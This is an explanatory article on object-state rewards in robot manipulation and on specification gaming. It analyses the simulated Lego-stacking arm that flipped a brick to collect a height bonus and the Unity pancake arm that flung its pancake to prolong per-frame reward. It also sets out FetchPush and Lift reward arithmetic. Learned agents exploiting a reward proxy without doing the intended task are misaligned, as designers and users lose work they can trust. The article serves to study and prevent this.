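# Robot manipulation rewards computed from object state, and how learned policies satisfied them

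## What is an object-state reward, and when does satisfying one count as gaming?

An object-state reward is a reward computed from the state of the object a robot is handling, such as its position, orientation or height, or what it is touching. Robot manipulation means moving objects by gripping, pushing, lifting or stacking them. Engineers can program these movements by hand or have the robot learn them through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. Someone has to write the formula for the reward, and in manipulation that formula often uses the object's state. Other rewards depend on camera images or on ratings from human judges.

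Some robots have learned behaviours that score well on an object-state reward without completing the intended task. For example, an arm that was meant to lift a Lego brick flipped it over instead, and a simulated pancake robot flung its pancake away. AI safety researchers call this specification gaming. Deciding whether a given behaviour counts requires a few technical terms, and the task of lifting a block off a table can introduce nearly all of them.

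### Learning to lift a block

OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* divides the setting into an agent and an environment. In the lifting task, the agent is the program that controls the arm, and the environment is everything the program acts on, including the table and the block. Many times a second, the agent receives an observation (such as the joint angles and the block's position), takes an action (such as moving the gripper slightly), and receives a reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions.

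An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends when the agent reaches a final state or time runs out. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the time limit keeps an agent from spending too long in situations where nothing of interest happens. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that many algorithms also discount later rewards, so they count for less than early ones, but the plain sum is close enough for rough arithmetic.

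The simplest reward for a block-lifting task depends only on whether the block is lifted. One such task is Lift, from robosuite, a library of simulated manipulation tasks. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) describes it as grasping a small red block accurately and raising it to a set height. In Lift's basic setting, the reward is 2.25 at every step when the block is up and zero at every other step. This is a sparse reward, meaning that it is nonzero only in states where the task counts as done. Sparse rewards make early training difficult. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random and almost never picks anything up, so nearly every episode returns zero and the algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from a wild swing.

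Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress. With shaping on, Lift gives up to 1 per step for bringing the gripper close to the cube, another 0.25 for grasping it and another 1 for lifting it. An episode lasts 1,000 steps by default, or 50 seconds at 20 steps a second. A policy that gripped the cube at once and held it up throughout would approach a return of 2,250 before any rescaling. A policy that gripped the cube but never raised it would approach 1,250, though it would earn nothing under the sparse reward. Shaping makes learning easier by rewarding things other than the finished task, but Lee (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a wrong sign, poor scaling or a forgotten failure case can yield high returns without task success. Lee advises engineers to track success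 and the separate reward terms as well as the total.

Papers differ in what they call a "sparse" reward. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) uses the term for a lifting reward that gives 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it, although rewarding the intermediate steps is shaping. Shaping is still in use. *SECOND-Grasp* (2026), a method for many-fingered hands, trains with separate terms for approaching the object, lifting it and carrying it towards a target, plus a bonus for getting close.

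### Where the numbers come from

All of this requires a program to determine, at each of those thousand steps, how far the gripper is from the cube and whether the cube has left the table. In simulation this takes almost no extra work, because a physics engine already stores the position, orientation and velocity of every body to compute the next instant, and anyone writing a reward can look them up. MuJoCo, the engine used for Lift and many similar tasks, is typical. OpenAI's *API reference* for a Python interface to it lists body positions, orientations, velocities and contacts as available fields, and the Docs.rs pages for a Rust interface describe one call that returns every detected contact and another that returns the contact force.

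The code for such a reward can be very short. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another simulator, has a lifting task with these two terms:

reaching term = 1 − tanh(10 *d*)

lifting term = max(0, *z* − *h* − 0.02) / 0.02

Here *d* is the distance in metres between the gripper and the cube, *z* is the height of the cube, and *h* is the height of the table. At the start, *z* is 2 cm above the table, so the lifting term is zero while the cube rests there and reaches 1 when the cube has risen another 2 cm.

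"The height of the cube" depends on which point of the cube is measured, and the formula uses the centre. When a 4 cm cube rests flat on the table, its centre is 2 cm above the surface. Tipping the cube onto one edge, without picking it up, raises the centre by about 8 mm, for which the lifting term gives a reward of 0.41.

Designers like simulator state because it describes the simulated world exactly, is available at every step, and can be turned into a reward with a few arithmetic operations. The reward is needed only during training, so it can use state that the deployed robot can't access. Lee calls such quantities privileged information and gives contact forces, exact velocities and object pose (position and orientation) as examples. In *Ada-BFM* (2026), a method for humanoid robots that handle objects, a part of the robot counts as touching the object when the force between them exceeds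 1 newton. The reward uses the contact readings and the object's state during training, but the deployed policy runs without them. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), the simulator also supplies the object's position and velocity during training, but the deployed robot has to infer them from camera images.

On a physical robot, getting the same numbers requires extra equipment, because the arm's sensors measure its joint angles but not the block's position. *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025) uses a depth camera and two models. SAM2 marks the pixels that belong to the object, and FoundationPose estimates the object's pose from the colour image, the depth map, the marked pixels and a 3D model of the object. *ReDOA* (2026) instead places trackers on the object. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026)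 relies on motion capture, which it lists as a limitation. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute use a 6.5 cm cube with a different colour on each face, which helps the cameras track it.

These set-ups mostly use the estimates as observations for the policy, but a reward computed on the real robot would need them too. The estimates can also go stale. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a humanoid robot's estimate of a ball's position comes with a flag for whether the ball is in view and the time since it was last seen, neither of which is needed when exact state is read from a simulator.

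### One reward in full

Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a set of simulated tasks that includes FetchPush. A robot arm has to move a block across a table to a target location, and its fingers stay locked so that it cannot grasp. The current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Push*, offers two rewards for the task. The first is dense, meaning that it changes with every bit of progress:

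*r* = −√((*x*_block − *x*_target)² + (*y*_block − *y*_target)² + (*z*_block − *z*_target)²)

At each step, the first reward is minus the straight-line distance, in metres, from the block to the target. The second reward, the default, is sparse. It is 0 at each step where the block is less than 0.05 m from the target, and −1 at every other step.

An episode has 50 steps at 25 steps a second, so it lasts two seconds. Suppose the block starts 20 cm from the target. If the arm never touches it, the dense return is 50 × (−0.20) = −10 and the sparse return is −50. Now suppose the block slides straight towards the target at 1 cm per step and stops on it, ignoring the time the gripper needs to reach the block. The dense return is then −1.9. The sparse return is −15, because the block spends its first 15 steps at 5 cm or more from the target.

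The formula leaves out much of the state available from the simulator. In FetchPush, the policy observes 25 numbers, including three for the block's rotation and three for its angular velocity, but the reward uses none of these six. A block that arrives on its side gets the same reward as one that arrives upright. Plappert and colleagues report that the learned behaviour is usually a mixture of pushing and rolling.

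They also found that the dense reward was typically the easier of the two to learn from when they used a standard learning algorithm on its own. The order reversed when they added Hindsight Experience Replay, which recomputes a failed attempt's rewards as if the place where the block ended up had been the target. One of the two reasons they suggest is that a dense reward biases the policy towards a particular strategy. For instance, a robot hand turning an object may do better to get a proper grip first, but the dense reward encourages it to move the object directly towards the goal.

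### Reward, success and intention

A task like FetchPush has a reward, a success condition and an intended outcome, which are easy to confuse. The reward is a number the policy receives at every step, for example −0.03 when the block is 3 cm from the target. The success condition is a yes-or-no test, here whether the block is within 5 cm of the target. Plappert and colleagues compare their algorithms by the share of test attempts that succeed, which puts dense and sparse training on one scale. Returns can't be compared this way, since the same slide of the block can have a return of −1.9 under the dense reward and −15 under the sparse one. The intended outcome is the state the designer wanted the reward to bring about, in which the block is at its target and, as the Farama Foundation specifies, stays there indefinitely.

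A block that comes to rest 4.9 cm away passes the success condition but still loses 0.049 of dense reward at every step. A block that shoots across the target and off the far side satisfies the condition for a few steps without achieving the intended outcome. This confusion is easiest to make with a sparse reward, because the designer uses the same test to reward the policy during training and to evaluate it afterwards, so the evaluation will not reveal a flaw in the test.

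How much the test should include depends on the task. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* counts a lift as complete when the robot has grasped the block and raised it 4 cm from the table. Requiring the grasp is sensible because a test of height alone would also accept a block that the arm had knocked into the air. But a test can reasonably omit part of the object's state. In a cuboid-moving task from the Max Planck Institute, the reward ignores orientation on the first three of four difficulty levels because the goal on those levels is only a position.

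A reward's proxy is the measured quantity it is based on, which someone chose to stand in for an outcome. In FetchPush the proxy is closeness to the target, and in the SAPIEN lifting term it is the height of the cube's centre.

### The definition of gaming, as two questions

In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as a "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the main reward function. They had collected around 60 examples by then. They add that whether a behaviour counts as gaming depends on the designer's aim. A loophole is a problem for someone who wants blocks stacked, but someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given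 objective has no reason to mind it, and may even take its discovery as a good sign.

Under the proxy-outcome test, behaviour counts as specification gaming if it satisfies the object-state reward (the proxy) but the intended outcome does not occur.

A FetchPush policy that rolls the block to its target and leaves it there satisfies the reward and achieves the intended outcome, so it is not gaming, even if the motion looks little like pushing. The definition does not depend on whether the behaviour is surprising. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which astonished human Go experts but helped the program AlphaGo do what its designers wanted. A policy that never reaches the block neither satisfies the reward nor achieves the outcome, and has simply failed to learn. A reward can also fail to register the intended outcome, as when a lifting reward uses the wrong table height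 and gives no reward for a properly lifted cube. This is a serious fault in the reward, but the policy has not exploited anything.

A sparse reward is either given or not, but a graded reward such as minus the distance has no natural threshold for being satisfied, and the definition does not set one. A reasonable reading is that a behaviour satisfies a graded proxy when it gets a return that the designer expected only real progress on the task to produce. This does not have to be the highest return available. In the FetchPush example, an untouched block already gives −10, so a return of −9.8 would not satisfy the proxy, while −1.9 clearly would.

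## Why was the Lego agent paid for flipping the brick?

A simulated robot arm collected a reward for lifting a Lego brick when it had only turned the brick over. The reward depended on whether the brick was more than 3 cm above the table, and at one stage the code measured that height at a point on the brick that rises when the brick is turned upside down. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) mention the flip in one clause of *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, as part of a list of things that went wrong while they were designing the reward. Later accounts made the flip famous, and some misstated what the reward was for.

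Popov and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know whether a general-purpose learning algorithm could master a long manipulation task in few enough attempts to train on a real robot. The task was to pick up a red Duplo brick from the table and stack it on a blue one. They simulated it in MuJoCo with a model of the Jaco, a commercial robot arm that they also had in their laboratory. At each step, the policy sets the speed of the arm's nine degrees of freedom, six in its joints and three in its fingers. An episode has 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each, so the arm has 7.5 seconds to reach the brick, grip it, carry it to the blue one and press it into place.

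At every step, the policy observed the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the pinch point, which is roughly where the fingertips would meet if the fingers closed. The distances can be computed from the other observations, but without them the arm needed two to three times as much practice. The policy therefore had access to the red brick's orientation throughout training, but the reward for grasping did not use it.

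The learning algorithm was Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, modified mainly to learn more from each step. On an easier task that began with the brick already in the gripper, the original algorithm made no visible progress towards stacking after a million steps, while a version that updated its networks 40 times per step produced its first successful policies after about 200,000. The harder problem on the full task was getting the arm to receive rewards at all, since the algorithm couldn't learn from rewards the arm never received.

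### A reward for each stage

The simplest reward for stacking is sparse, giving 1 at every step when the red brick is in place on the blue one. An untrained arm would almost never receive it, so Popov and colleagues divided the task into stages and rewarded each one.

| Stage | What the reward depends on | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pinch point inside a box around the red brick | 0.125 |
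| Grasp | Red brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | Red brick in place on the blue brick | 1 |
| Approach to the red brick | Distance from pinch point to red brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Approach to the blue brick | Distance from red brick to its place on the blue one, once "grasped" | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The amounts in the table don't add up over stages. At each step, the agent receives the reward for the most advanced stage it has reached, which the full version of the reward expresses as four cases:

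- 1, if the red brick is stacked;
- 0.25 + 0.25 *s*, if it is not stacked but passes the grasp test;
- 0.125, if it passes neither test but the pinch point is at the brick;
- 0.125 *a*, in every other situation.

Here *a* = 1 − tanh²(*k*₁*d*₁), where *d*₁ is the distance from the pinch point to the red brick, and *s* = 1 − tanh²(*k*₂*d*₂), where *d*₂ is the distance from the red brick to its place on the blue brick. Both *a* and *s* are 1 at zero distance and fall towards 0 as the distance grows, at rates set by the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂.

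Only the second case matters for the flip. Its formula is *b* > *θ*, where *b* is the height of the red brick above the table and *θ* is the threshold. Although the case's name suggests a test of whether the fingers are holding the brick, the formula contains no contact force, finger position or orientation. Popov and colleagues justify this in their table by saying that a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

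That remark assumes that any brick the arm is not holding has a measured height of less than 3 cm. If that is true, height is a good substitute for grip and much easier to compute. Whether it is true depends on the size of the brick and on which point of the brick the code uses to measure height. The published definition of *b* is the brick's height above the table and doesn't specify a point, although the definitions for reaching and stacking refer to a site roughly at the brick's centre. Popov and colleagues say the flip occurred because the grasping reward was "calculated with the wrong reference point".

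### How high is an upside-down brick?

Popov and colleagues don't say which point on the brick was the wrong one. In an essay on the difficulties of reinforcement learning, Irpan (2018), a researcher at Google Brain, identifies it as the bottom face.

The bottom face is a natural choice because, while the brick stays level, the height of that face equals the gap under the brick, with no correction for the brick's own size. The height is zero when the brick stands upright on the table and 3 cm when the arm lifts it straight up by 3 cm. Once the brick turns, the height may no longer equal the gap, because "bottom face" always refers to the same side of the brick, whichever way that side points.

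To see how much difference this makes, treat the brick as a plain box of height *H* and width *w*, and roll it sideways through an angle *φ* while some part of it stays on the table. At *φ* = 0° it stands upright, at 90° it lies on its side and at 180° it is upside down. The centre of the whole brick is then at height

*c* = (*w*/2) sin *φ* + (*H*/2) |cos *φ*|

The centre of the bottom face is half a brick-height away from this point, in the direction that was originally down. Its height is therefore *c* − (*H*/2) cos *φ*, or

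*b* = (*w*/2) sin *φ* + (*H*/2) (|cos *φ*| − cos *φ*)

During the first quarter-turn, the second term is zero, and the face rises only because the brick is tilting. After that, the second term becomes *H* |cos *φ*|, and the face that started on the table moves toward the top.

The next table gives the heights for a brick at rest in each position. The figures in centimetres assume *H* = 4 cm and *w* = 5 cm, which are example dimensions, not those of the brick in the experiment.

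| Position of the brick | Centre of bottom face | Centre of brick | Lowest point of brick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0 | *H*/2 = 2 cm | 0 |
| On its side | *w*/2 = 2.5 cm | *w*/2 = 2.5 cm | 0 |
| Upside down | *H* = 4 cm | *H*/2 = 2 cm | 0 |

With these dimensions and a 3 cm threshold, the agent just misses the grasping reward when the brick is on its side and gets it when the brick is upside down. The bottom face rises past 3 cm when the brick has turned about 98°, slightly beyond lying on its side, and stays above 3 cm for the rest of the turn. The agent can roll the brick over by pushing against one side, without closing its fingers on it. The brick then stays upside down on its own, so it passes the grasp test at every remaining step.

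An upside-down brick breaks the assumption in the reward table if *H* > *θ*, and a brick on its side breaks it if *w*/2 > *θ*. A long brick standing on one end breaks it if half its length exceeds *θ*. A brick less than 3 cm tall would not reach a 3 cm threshold by lying upside down, so the arm would have had to stand it on end or prop it against something. If the threshold was 3 cm when the flip appeared, the simulated brick must have been large enough for one of these positions to pass.

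The geometry also gives some support to Irpan's identification of the point. Turning a brick upside down leaves its centre at the same height and brings its top face down to the table. Of the obvious candidates, only the bottom face ends up higher, so only a reward based on its height would favour a complete flip.

Measuring from the centre would have stopped the upside-down brick from passing, but the assumption in the table would still have been false. With the illustrative brick balanced on one of its long edges, its centre is half the diagonal of its cross-section above the table, √(*w*² + *H*²)/2, or about 3.2 cm. An arm that propped the brick in that position would still collect the reward. Measuring from the lowest point is safer because that point stays at zero in every position on the table, so the reward would require 3 cm of clear space under the brick. Even this measurement can't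 detect a grip, which would require information about the fingers. A brick in mid-air after a hard knock would pass, and so would one lying crookedly on top of the blue brick, if the blue brick were more than 3 cm tall.

### What the retellings changed

Flipping the red brick earned the agent a bonus for lifting, but not the reward for stacking, which requires the red brick to be in its place on the blue one. The flipped brick lay upside down on the table, so the agent received 0.25 per step, or slightly more under the full reward if the brick happened to lie close to the blue one.

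Irpan correctly describes the reward as one for the initial lifting motion. He also writes that it depended on how high the red brick was, which could mean either a height threshold or a reward that increased with height. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues published two years later, the desired outcome is a red block on top of a blue one, and the agent is "rewarded for the height of the bottom face of the red block". Most readers would take this to mean that the reward increased with height, and that the researchers were trying to define a finished stack by the height of the bottom face. Further on, Krakovna and colleagues encourage the second of these readings by using the example to show how difficult it is to specify a desired final outcome. They also say that the height counted only when the agent was not touching the block, a condition that does not appear in the formulas of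 Popov and colleagues.

One reader of the post pointed out that if the reward increased with the height of the bottom face, the robot could have earned more by putting the red brick upside down on top of the blue one. Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed bonus for grasping, which the agent received whenever the bottom face was above 3 cm. Stacking the brick upside down would have been a harder way to get the same bonus. Krakovna agreed that the post made the reward sound proportional to height and promised to correct it in a later version, but DeepMind's page still had the original wording in July 2026.

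A shorter account in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a spreadsheet of such cases from many fields, is closer to the original. In that account, the agent is rewarded for getting the bottom face above "a certain threshold" and learns to flip the block "instead of lifting it". The entry credits Irpan as the source of the example and Popov and colleagues as the original. It does not mention that the reward was for an intermediate stage, so a reader could still think the team had tried to define stacking by height alone.

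The DeepMind team had a separate test for whether the bricks were stacked. The fault was in a bonus, based on the height of the brick's bottom face, that they had added to help the arm get that far. The bonus was fixed once the bottom face was above 3 cm, so the arm had no reason to do anything further with the brick for the sake of height. Raising the face to 10 cm would not have increased the bonus.

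The case still counts as specification gaming even though the flaw was in a shaping reward, because the definition covers auxiliary rewards too. The agent satisfied the proxy, which was the height of the brick at the chosen point, but the brick was neither in the gripper nor on the other brick, as the proxy was meant to indicate.

Retellings also tend to leave out that Popov and colleagues, who ran into the flipping problem while designing the reward, went on to train policies that stacked the bricks reliably.

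### Which rewards were enough?

The reward included a bonus for grasping because the task was very hard to learn without it. Popov and colleagues showed this by training agents on the full task with four different rewards. For each condition, they trained ten agents that differed only in the random initial values of their networks, and they tested each agent on ten episodes after every 30 episodes of training.

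In the first set of experiments, every episode began with both bricks on the table. With the sparse reward for stacking alone, the agents learned nothing. When the bonus for grasping was added, they learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the bonus for reaching helped them learn to grasp much faster, but they still made no progress towards stacking. Only the full reward, with the two smooth distance terms, led to policies that completed the task.

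The formulas suggest why the agent stalled at grasping. Without the smooth terms, the reward for a lifted brick is 0.25 whether it is directly above the blue brick or at the far side of the table, so useful movements earn no more than useless ones until the bricks are together. The smooth term raises the reward from 0.25 towards 0.5 as the red brick approaches its place. This gives the algorithm a reward for partial progress, as the dense reward in FetchPush does for a sliding block.

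Stalling at an intermediate stage is different from flipping the brick. An agent that really picks the brick up has achieved what the grasping bonus was supposed to encourage, and has then failed to learn the rest. Popov and colleagues describe another failure of this kind, in which the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. Neither reward takes any account of how the fingers hold the brick. One depends on the position of the pinch point and the other on the height of the brick, so a grip that would get in the way later is worth as much as a good one. Fingers wrapped around the underside, for example, might lift the brick perfectly well and then prevent it from settling onto the brick below. The arm has to pick the brick up in a sensible way at the start, but the reason for doing so only appears at the end. (Another of their agents kept holding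 the brick rather than stacking it.)

Correcting the reference point would prevent the flip but would not improve the grip. To improve the grip, the reward would have to measure its quality directly, or give enough weight to the later stages for the algorithm to discover which grips lead to a stack. Popov and colleagues describe this kind of difficulty when they warn that shaping rewards for tasks with several stages are often far from obvious and that a small mistake can make learning fail completely. They add that a shaping reward usually changes which behaviour is best under the reward.

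In its graphs of average return on the full task, the team treats a return above 100 as the sign of a policy that stacks reliably. An episode has 150 steps, and a step without a completed stack brings at most 0.5, so an agent that never stacked could not exceed 75. A return above 100 therefore rules out a policy that only collected the bonuses, whether by flipping the brick or by holding it in the air.

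### Starting closer to the goal

Irpan discusses two ways to deal with a reward like this one. The first is to reward only the finished stack, which removes the bonus the agent got for flipping the brick but often leaves it with too little to learn from. The second is to keep the shaping rewards and adjust their terms and coefficients until the agent behaves correctly, which Irpan calls "a very unfulfilling fight". Popov and colleagues also tried changing the situations in which episodes began, while keeping the arm, the bricks and the reward the same.

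In the simpler version, some episodes began with both bricks on the table and others with the red brick already in the gripper. An agent that starts with the brick in its gripper is much more likely to stack the bricks by chance, and what it learns also helps in episodes that start with both bricks on the table. All three rewards with shaping gave better results than before. With only the bonus for grasping and the reward for stacking, some agents now learned the whole task. Agents given only the sparse reward still didn't learn it.

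The second version started episodes from points throughout a successful attempt. Before each episode, the program chose a random number of steps, up to the number that a solution normally takes, and let a previously trained controller operate the arm for that long. The learning agent then took over, sometimes with the brick still on the table and sometimes moments before the stack was complete. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, but the tests still lasted the full 150.

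With these starting points, the sparse reward was enough for every agent to learn a robust policy for the full task within 1 million steps of experience. Learning with the full shaping reward took just under 10 million steps when episodes began at the table. At 50 milliseconds a step, a million steps take about 14 hours of robot time, or 52 minutes if split among 16 robots. The agents received no reward for reaching, lifting or carrying the brick, so they could not earn an intermediate bonus by flipping it.

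This success required a controller that could already do the task. Popov and colleagues used one they had trained earlier, and they suggest that a human demonstrator could fill the same role on a real robot. The method has no trajectories to start from if nobody can yet demonstrate the task and no existing policy can perform it. But when a demonstration is available, it can provide much of the guidance that a shaping reward would, and nobody has to decide what height counts as a lift.

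Popov and colleagues tested the trained policies on each task from 1,000 random starting positions. The success rate was 99.2% for grasping, 98.2% for stacking a brick that was already in the gripper, and 95.5% for the complete task. The last figure is the best evidence that the flip came from a fault in one draft of the reward, not from a limit on what the algorithm could learn. All three figures come from simulation. The team reports a generally good match between simulation and the physical arm in its first experiments, but gives no success rate for stacking on the real robot.

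The grasping figure needs a little more care than the stacking figure, because a grasp counted as successful when the brick's height exceeded 3 cm. If that height was measured at the bottom face, a flipped brick could have counted as a successful grasp in the evaluation as well as in the reward. The published result presumably uses the corrected reference point, since Popov and colleagues list the flip among the failures they encountered while designing the reward.

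## What was the pancake robot rewarded for, and what did it do?

The simulated pancake robot earned a small, fixed reward for every frame until the pancake hit the floor. Its designer wanted the arm to keep the pancake in the pan for as long as possible. Instead, the arm flung the pancake as far as it could and kept earning the reward while the pancake was in the air.

The pancake robot was one developer's hobby project, whereas a research team at DeepMind ran the Lego experiment. The developer built it with Unity, a video game engine, and ML-Agents, a Unity plug-in for training simulated characters and machines by reinforcement learning. The developer couldn't cook, so the long-term plan was an arm that could make pancakes. The first tests involved handling a single pancake.

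### A reward for every frame

The first arm had three rigid limbs connected by joints. Gravity acted on all of its parts, and the policy moved it by applying a torque, or twisting force, to each joint. An episode ended when the pancake hit the floor. If *r* is the reward per frame and *N* is the number of frames before the pancake lands on the floor, then

return = *r* × *N*

The pancake's state affects this formula only through contact with the floor, which ends the episode. Until then, the amount per frame is the same whether the pancake is in the pan, above it or on the other side of the room. The developer's reasoning was sensible but incomplete, since a pancake is off the floor both when it is in the pan and when it is in the air.

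To see how much a throw can earn, suppose that the pan is *h* metres above the floor and the pancake leaves it with an upward speed of *u*. Ignoring air resistance, it reaches the floor after

*t* = (*u* + √(*u*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

seconds, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². The developer did not publish the dimensions, so the figures in this table assume a pan 1 m above the floor, a throwing speed of 5 m/s and 50 frames per second.

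| How the pancake leaves the pan | Time before the floor | Frames rewarded | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides off the edge | 0.45 s | about 23 | almost none |
| Thrown upwards at 45° | 0.94 s | about 47 | 3.3 m |
| Thrown straight up | 1.19 s | about 60 | none |

An untrained arm moves at random and soon spills the pancake. If a movement happens to toss the pancake upwards, the episode lasts longer and has a higher return, so the algorithm favours similar movements. A policy can improve in this way for some time without keeping the pancake in the pan any longer, although the developer noted that keeping it there would have given a higher total reward.

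### How the story changes in summary

The simulated pancake-making robot was rewarded for each frame before the pancake reached the floor, and a pancake resting in the pan earned exactly as much per frame as one in flight. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the robot as learning to throw the pancake "as high in the air as possible" to maximise its "time away from the ground". This is accurate if "the ground" means the floor and time in the pan counts as time away from it, but because the description is about a high throw, many readers will conclude that the robot was rewarded for keeping the pancake in the air. The developer's account can easily be misread the same way, because it describes the effect of the throw, which was to maximise the pancake's time in the air.

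The intended behaviour earned reward at the full rate, but so did a behaviour the designer hadn't thought of. Rewarding time in the air would have been a different mistake, because a pancake sitting in the pan would have earned nothing, and the designer would have been rewarding the opposite of what they wanted.

The entry also describes the arm throwing the pancake as high as possible, while the developer wrote that it flung the pancake as far as possible. Only height helps under this reward, because sideways speed doesn't delay the landing. In the table above, the throw at 45° covers more than 3 m but earns about 13 fewer frames than the throw straight up. If the arm did throw for distance, it wasted some of its effort. Its joints may have made it easier to throw forwards than upwards, or "far" may have been a loose description of a wild throw, but the developer's account doesn't settle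 which.

The developer first wanted the robot arm to keep the pancake in the pan, and later to land it on a plate. Flipping was not a goal, and none of the rewards the developer describes used the pancake's orientation.

### Paying for closeness to the pan

The developer fixed the problem by adding a reward for how close the pancake was to the centre of the pan. The arm still earned the small reward for each frame, and the episode still ended when the pancake hit the floor. Writing *d* for the distance from the pancake to the centre of the pan, and *c*(*d*) for a number of points that falls as *d* grows, the return became

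return = sum over all frames of (*r* + *c*(*d*))

The developer doesn't give the formula for *c*, but under any function that decreases with distance, a frame with the pancake flying away from the pan earns less than a frame with it at the pan's centre. Under the first reward, both frames earned the same amount.

The new policy kept the pancake in the pan until the end of the episode. Its movements were very jittery, which is unsurprising because the reward did not penalize the arm for shaking as long as the pancake stayed near the centre. The developer reduced the jitter without changing the reward by adjusting the physics, for example increasing friction and angular drag (resistance to rotation).

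The pancake reward did not measure where the pancake was in relation to the pan, so the developer had to add that measurement. The Lego reward needed only a different reference point to stop giving its bonus for an upside-down brick.

### Landing the pancake on a plate

For harder tasks, the developer wanted controls more like those of a real robot arm. The limbs became kinematic, meaning that a program set their movements directly and gravity or collisions couldn't move them. The policy now rotated each joint instead of applying a torque. At first, the program rotated the limbs in the ordinary way, which made the pan jump from one position to the next, and the pancake fell straight through it. The developer fixed this by using a rotation command designed for physical bodies and issuing it in time with the physics engine. The fault would have made it hard for a policy to learn to hold the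 pancake in the pan, but the developer doesn't report any policy exploiting it.

The next task was to toss the pancake onto a plate. The arm did well when the plate stayed in one place but struggled when the plate moved between attempts. The developer therefore used curriculum learning, which starts with an easy version of a task and makes it harder as the agent improves. Training began with a stationary plate. Once the arm's reward rose above 60, the program shifted the plate randomly before each attempt, by up to 0.4 m along each horizontal direction. When the reward reached 60 again, the limit rose to 0.8 m, and then to 1.2 m.

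The arm's errors grew when the plate began to move, but the staged training let it learn to hit plates in different positions. The developer reports neither the formula behind the threshold of 60 nor the share of pancakes that landed on the plate, so it is hard to say how well the arm learned this. Popov and colleagues had also made their task easier to learn, but they did so by starting episodes closer to the goal, while this developer moved the goal further away in stages.

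At this stage the developer wanted the arm to throw the pancake out of the pan. The arm had also done this at the start, which was a failure only because the aim then was to keep the pancake in the pan.

### A physical robot that flipped pancakes

A real robot learned to flip a pancake and catch it eight years before the date that *Specification Gaming Examples* gives for the Unity project. In *Robot Motor Skill Coordination with EM-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kormushev, Calinon and Caldwell (2010) attached a frying pan to a Barrett WAM, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to toss the pancake so that it turned 180 degrees and landed back in the pan.

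The artificial pancake weighed only 26 grams, so air currents could disturb its flight. One side was white and the other yellow, which made a flip easy to see. A motion-capture system with 12 cameras tracked four reflective markers on the pancake to measure its position and orientation 30 times a second.

Kormushev and colleagues built the robot's starting policy from a single successful demonstration, in which one of them guided the arm through a flip by hand. They preferred one good demonstration to an average of several because averaging might have smoothed away the sharp accelerations that a toss requires.

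The policy divided the movement into eight overlapping parts. In each part, the arm behaved as though a spring were pulling the pan towards a point. Learning adjusted the point's position (three numbers) and the spring's stiffness in and between the three directions (nine numbers), for a total of 96 numbers across the eight parts.

After each attempt, the algorithm took the six best attempts so far and averaged the differences between their settings and the current ones, giving more weight to attempts with higher returns. If there had been only two attempts, with returns of 0.9 and 0.7, the first would have had 56% of the influence on the next policy and the second 44%.

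### What the 2010 reward measured

The robot received one reward per attempt. The program computed it at the moment when the falling pancake passed a set height above the pan:

*r* = 0.5 × (*α*/180°) + 0.5 × e^(−*d*) + 0.5 × *h*

Here *α* is the angle between the starting and current directions of the pancake's face, *d* is the distance between the pancake and the pan, and *h* is the greatest height the pancake reached.

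The first term rewards a flip. It is 0.5 when the pancake has turned over and zero when the same side is facing up again, so a complete somersault earns nothing from it. Spinning flat like a frisbee also earns nothing, because it doesn't change which way the pancake's face points. The second term links the reward to a catch, since it is largest when the pancake comes down close to the pan's centre. The return also depends on the pancake falling past the set height, so it is zero if the pancake never leaves the pan.

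The next table compares this reward with the two that the Unity developer used for keeping the pancake in the pan.

| What the pancake does | Unity, first reward | Unity, after the repair | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests in the middle of the pan | Full rate every frame | Highest rate every frame | Zero |
| Flies across the room the same way up | Full rate until it hits the floor | Lower rate as it gets further away | Reward for height, very little for closeness |
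| Turns over in the air and comes down at the pan | Full rate every frame | Lower rate while it is in the air | Reward for turning, closeness and height |

In one attempt that Kormushev and colleagues describe, the robot caught the pancake after it had turned only 90 degrees, for a return of 0.7. In another, the pancake turned all the way over and the robot caught it, for a return of 0.9. The turning term accounts for 0.25 of the first return and 0.5 of the second, which leaves 0.45 and 0.40 for closeness and height together. The half-finished flip scored slightly higher on those two terms, which narrowed the gap between the failed and successful attempts from 0.25 to 0.2.

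In principle, the reward could also have given a higher return to a very high throw that turned the pancake over but missed the pan than to a modest flip that landed in it. The height term has no upper limit, while landing far from the pan loses at most the 0.5 available for closeness. Kormushev and colleagues don't report any such behaviour. Their robot started from a human demonstration and made few attempts, so it probably never came near such a throw. They also stopped training only when the robot could flip the pancake successfully and repeatedly with a return of at least 0.9, so a high return alone was not enough.

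### The catch that nobody designed

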